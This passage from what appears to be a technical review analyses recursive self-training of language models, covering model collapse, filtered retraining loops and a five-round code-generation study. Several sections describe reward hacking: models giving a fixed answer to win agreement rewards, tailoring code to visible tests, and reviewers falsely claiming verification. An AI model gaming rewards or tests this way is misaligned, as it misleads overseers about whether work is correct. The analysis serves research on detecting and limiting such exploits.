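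Wang and colleagues report the same rise, plateau and decline for every self-training method they ran for 15 rounds, apparently including R-Diverse. R-Diverse's penalties may therefore only delay the decline beyond the five rounds that Li and colleagues tested. The pattern also appeared with Llama-3.1-8B and in code generation.

To predict the decline, Wang and colleagues train a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder it finds the next round's text to predict. If the small model fits the old data perfectly, this difference is

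gain = KL(new ‖ old) + H(new) − H(old)

where H is entropy. In the R-Zero run, the gain reached about zero at round three, one round before accuracy peaked. Stopping once it had stayed low for two rounds raised average accuracy across the methods from 39.0% to 46.3%.

In the paper, zero gain is interpreted as a sign that the new round contains nothing new, but a collapse in variety can also produce it. Suppose the old data contained four equally common solutions and the new data contains only one of them. The KL divergence is ln 4 and the entropy falls by ln 4, so the gain is zero even though three solutions have disappeared. Stopping would be sensible in either case. But a new exploit would make the text less familiar and could raise the gain. The full method also gives unfamiliar outputs more weight in training, so it might speed up an exploit that the reward favours.

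Rewards based on agreement can be exploited more directly, since a Solver that always answers "7" agrees with itself perfectly and earns the full reward. Lin cites 2025 work by Shafayat and colleagues in which models trained for a long time on their own majority answers learned to ignore the question and give a fixed response. R-Zero partly protects against this by training the Solver only on questions it answers inconsistently, but this filter measures only whether the answers differ, not whether they are wrong.

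### What prompt search might add

None of these experiments searched for prompts between rounds, so the effect of doing so must be inferred. Prompt search might recover some of the lost variety by bringing back solutions that have become rare under the bare prompt. P²O's templates similarly helped with questions that its models almost never solved, and R-Few kept its questions varied partly by changing the examples in the Challenger's prompt.

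A prompt that produces one reliable solution will outscore one that produces several less reliable solutions. Prompt search would therefore tend to restore variety on problems the model was failing and do little for the rest. It also would not fix unstable training, because a better prompt changes the outputs the model learns from but not how noisy each update is.

Prompt search could also find exploits much sooner. R-Zero's questions became longer over dozens of training steps, whereas an optimiser that read the rewards could ask for long questions with many conditions in a single revision. With a code grader, it could tell the model to tailor programs to the visible tests, a strategy that Lin's models would have had to discover by chance among their own samples. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by running the same rounds with and without prompt search and counting the exploits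 and distinct correct solutions in each case.

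## Recursive training with a filter: model collapse and code review gates

R-Zero's models lost variety while being trained to earn a reward, but repeated training can reduce variety even when nothing selects among the outputs. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Each model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's outputs. Some rare outputs are missing from the sample by chance, so the next model produces them less often or not at all, and later models learn from this narrower range. Their experiments covered simple statistical models, small image generators and a language model. Every round used the same number of samples, all from the latest model.

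### Losing variety without selection

Suppose a model writes N outputs and the next model reproduces them in exactly the same proportions. In this idealised loop, an output missing from the sample cannot appear in any later generation.

One measure of diversity is the chance that two outputs differ. Two outputs from the new model copy the same sample with probability 1/N, and then they are identical. Otherwise they copy two separate samples, which differ as often as two outputs of the old model did. On average, therefore,

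diversity after = (1 − 1/N) × diversity before

Five rounds leave (7/8)⁵, or about 51%, of the original diversity when N = 8, and 99.9% when N = 5,000. Population geneticists use the same calculation for how small populations lose gene variants by chance.

This loss favours no particular output, so an exploit found in 1% of outputs keeps an average share of 1% across runs, however many rounds follow. In about 99 runs out of 100 it eventually disappears, and in the remaining run it spreads to every output.

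Selection reduces variety by favoring the same outputs every round, and larger samples don't prevent this. If two outputs start out equally common and one passes the metric twice as often, five rounds cut diversity to 12% of its original value with unlimited samples. Engineers can distinguish selection from chance by repeating a run with different random seeds and with larger samples. Chance eliminates different outputs in different runs and has less effect as samples grow, while selection keeps eliminating the same ones.

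Selection can also raise diversity for a while. In the worked model where the exploit's odds double each round, honest and exploiting reviews become more evenly mixed until about round seven. A rising diversity score is therefore not evidence that an exploit has stopped spreading.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that collapse depends on discarding old data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. When each new model learned only from the previous model's stories, error on real stories rose each round. When they added each batch of generated stories to the original data and all earlier batches, the error stayed level or fell. Equally large sets of purely generated stories still made the models worse, though more slowly, so the larger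 training set doesn't explain this result.

Linear regression shows why keeping the data helps. Each model estimates d coefficients from T examples per round, with noise of variance σ², and its predictions plus new noise become the next batch of labels. The test error of the nth model is

replacing data: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

keeping data: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise adds 1/n² to the squared error. The hundredth model's error is 100 times the first model's if each batch replaces the last, but 1.63 times if the batches accumulate.

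The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and that each round has more examples than coefficients. Every round uses the same inputs, and no filter is applied. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe pointed out to Gerstgrasser and colleagues that keeping the original data is essential. If the training set grows at the same rate but contains only output from the latest model, the error still increases without limit, roughly with the logarithm of n.

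Part of the disagreement is about the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, mean any drop in performance caused by generated training data. The hundredth regression model avoided collapse only by the first definition. Training on 99 batches of generated data left its error 63% higher than the first model's, while 100 batches of real data would have cut the error to less than a hundredth of the first model's.

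Even when Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the data, an image generator trained on faces lost variety. Its error rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. They also cite an earlier experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which a different image model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly despite accumulated data.

### Retraining on the outputs a filter prefers

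Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, added a filter to the loop. The model produces K outputs, and a user or program picks one of them with probability proportional to eʳ, where r is the output's reward. The next model learns the distribution of the chosen outputs perfectly. Each round then satisfies

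E_new[eʳ] ≥ E_old[eʳ] + ((K − 1)/K) × Var_old[eʳ] / e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward the starting model can reach. As long as some outputs score better than others, the average reward must rise. It cannot rise forever, so the variance of the reward shrinks to zero. The proof requires unlimited samples, a model that can represent any distribution, and a reward that is bounded and never changes.

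If the starting model gives the top-scoring outputs some positive probability, the loop converges on those outputs and keeps them in their original proportions. Suppose 3% of the code reviewer's original reviews are honest and get full marks, 1% falsely claim verification and get full marks, and the rest score lower. The loop ends with 75% honest reviews and 25% false ones. If only false claims can earn full marks, it ends with only false claims, however rare they were at the start. The theorem holds whether or not the reward measures the intended task, so the loop is guaranteed to improve the reviewer only if the reward is correct, and otherwise it entrenches the exploit.

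When K is very large, t rounds of this selection produce the same model as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. Each further round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty, even though the selection rule stays the same.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on an image generator trained on ten classes of pictures. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator produced almost nothing but aeroplanes after ten rounds. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class. The reward rose again, but the mix of classes became steadily more uneven, even though the reward was not designed to favour any class. The classifier was presumably more confident about some classes than others, and the loop amplified the difference.

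Mixing in two real pictures for every selected one kept the classes roughly balanced, though the reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues prove that with λ selected outputs for every real one, the KL divergence from the real data never exceeds −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)), provided λ is below 1/(K − 1), which means selected outputs must make up less than 1/K of the training data. Picking one output from K can make it at most K times as common, so a share below 1/K cancels even the fastest possible growth. With K = 4 and one selected output for every five real ones, the bound is 0.92 nats in every round. The picture experiment suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary.

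The same reasoning applies to the worked model of exploit growth. The next table gives the exploit's share after ten rounds, starting from 1%, when its odds double or grow sixfold per round before any mixing. This assumes that the human-written reviews contain no exploits and that each model reproduces its training mix exactly.

| Training data in each round | Odds × 2 | Odds × 6 |
|---|---|---|
| New accepted outputs only | 91% | over 99.9% |
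| 95% new accepted outputs, 5% human-written | 79% | 94% |
| Half new accepted outputs, half human-written | 0.9% | 40% |
| Original data plus all accepted outputs so far, in equal batches | 5.5% | 51% |

A small amount of human data barely slows the exploit, but a large amount can stop it or cap its share of the data. Keeping all the old data delays the exploit considerably, but the exploit's share keeps rising because each new batch has a higher share of exploits than the model that wrote it. These results are calculated rather than measured, and models that generalise from human examples might do better. R-Few, for instance, kept its generated questions varied with only a small amount of human data.

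Retained human data would protect the weights but not the prompt, so the next search could still bring the exploit back. The protection also depends on the quality of the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image model when attackers manipulated which pictures passed selection.

### How accurate the filter has to be

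A filter can make many mistakes and still help. Feng and colleagues analysed a two-class problem in which a model labels examples wrongly with probability p. The filter keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a classifier trained on the kept examples becomes perfect if p is below

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and learns exactly the wrong answers if p is above it. At the threshold, correct and wrong labels are equally common among the kept examples. With no filter, p* is 50%. A filter that keeps 90% of correct labels and 45% of wrong ones raises it to 67%. But if wrong labels pass twice as often as correct ones, as a successful exploit would, p* falls to 33% and filtering is worse than keeping everything.

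The sudden jump from all correct to all wrong depends on the classifier learning the majority answer. A language model that reproduces its accepted outputs would also reproduce the minority answers. Its errors would therefore shrink gradually, as in the odds model, and only if the filter favours correct outputs.

A model's confidence in its own outputs can be a poor filter. In one experiment, a network predicted the eigenvalues of small matrices, which a program can check exactly. For 60.4% of problems, at least one of 50 candidate answers was within 1% of the truth. The candidate the network rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2% of problems, slightly worse than the 20.2% for a single greedy answer.

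A stronger judge doesn't guarantee better results either. For news summaries written by Llama-2, Feng and colleagues got better results when Llama-2 selected the training examples than when the stronger Llama-3 did. A judge's usefulness depends on how much more often it accepts good outputs than bad ones from the particular model it is judging. Engineers can estimate this from a small sample with trusted labels.

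### Five rounds of generated code

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared outside filters with self-review in repeated training of four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a gate chose 5,000 of the programs, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps.

Two of the gates used rules that didn't depend on the model. One accepted programs that compiled in Python, and the other accepted programs of at least 50 tokens with little repetition. The two self-review gates ranked 20,000 programs and kept the top quarter. One ranked them from most to least predictable by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model. The other ranked them by how strongly the model favoured the label "good" over "bad".

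None of these gates checked whether a program solved its task. Two benchmarks that run programs against tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, measured this independently. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, then on MBPP+.

| Gate | SantaCoder | StarCoder2 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Code Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 / 29.4 | 27.4 / 49.2 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 28.7 / 38.8 |
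| None, after five rounds | 7.3 / 1.9 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 13.4 / 21.4 |
| Compiles | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.5 / 7.4 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 17.1 / 9.0 |
| Length and repetition | 6.1 / 6.9 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 11.0 / 13.2 |
| Own perplexity | 6.1 / 3.2 | 8.5 / 11.4 | 8.5 / 10.1 | 13.4 / 17.5 |
| Own good/bad score | 10.4 / 5.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 | 12.2 / 7.1 | 15.9 / 14.8 |

Every model ended below its starting score on both benchmarks under every gate. Self-review was not consistently worse than the outside rules. The good/bad gate gave the best HumanEval+ result for three models, while StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best on MBPP+ with no gate.

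The differences between gates are less certain than the overall decline. Song and colleagues state that they drew 200 programs per problem, but the scores in their detailed results all correspond to whole numbers of solved problems, as a single attempt per problem would give. If there was only one attempt, SantaCoder's best and worst HumanEval+ results are only seven problems apart out of 164. Each result also comes from one training run. In a test that randomly reversed some of the compile gate's decisions, Qwen2.5-Coder kept 23% of its original score on the basic HumanEval benchmark with no reversals, 4% with 5% of decisions reversed, and 26% with 20% reversed. This erratic pattern suggests that results vary widely between runs by chance.

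Without a gate, average HumanEval+ scores fell from 27.6% to 17.5% in the first round, then to 14.0%, 12.2%, 11.0% and 8.8%. The largest drop came in the first round, which accounted for more than half of the total loss, before any model had trained on the output of a model already damaged by the loop.

Selection alone can't explain these losses. In an idealised loop without a gate, the share of correct programs stays the same on average. A compile gate should raise it, because correct programs compile and some wrong ones don't. In the neutral calculation, drawing 5,000 samples also loses very little variety by chance, although having few samples per prompt could increase the loss. The fine-tuning itself is the more likely cause. It may have taught the models a narrow style or damaged abilities that the 5,000 programs didn't exercise. Training the same models for as long on 5,000 human-written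 programs would show how much of the decline comes from generated data, but Song and colleagues report no such control.

The compile gate also did less than its headline figures suggest. In a sample of 500 programs after ten rounds with this gate, 89.4% counted as valid, but only 11.4% ran without an error. The other 78.0% stopped because a library was missing. Even a program that runs may solve the wrong problem. A gate that ran tests for each task would better show whether outside verification prevents the decline.

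Song and colleagues also tried adding 5% fresh, verified data each round to a loop with an execution-based filter. After five rounds, the model retained 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% with the same filter alone. This is consistent with the calculation that 5% is too little to restrain a loop, but a single run isn't enough to show that the fresh data did harm. The experiment also doesn't test the remedy of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because the loop didn't keep its earlier data.

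Song and colleagues claim that the good/bad gate became a rubber stamp, with acceptance scores rising while correctness fell, but they don't publish the underlying scores by round. The gate's pass rate could not rise, because it always kept the top 25%. The reported pass rate for the perplexity gate did rise for SantaCoder, from 16.7% to 23.5%, but stayed flat for StarCoder2. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, repeats the claim that acceptance scores can rise as correctness declines and cites this experiment.

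They do prove that a gate has no effect if it gives every program the model is likely to write the same chance of acceptance. A gate that always rejects three quarters of the programs doesn't necessarily meet that condition. When its scores stop tracking correctness, it may still select for something else, such as a familiar style. The perplexity gate selects for predictability by design, which could speed up the loss of variety. In a related result, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error rose faster when they replaced old data and sampled at a lower temperature, which also favours predictable text. To find out whether the good/bad gate really came to approve programs regardless of correctness, researchers could save its raw scores each round and compare them with test results for accepted and rejected programs.
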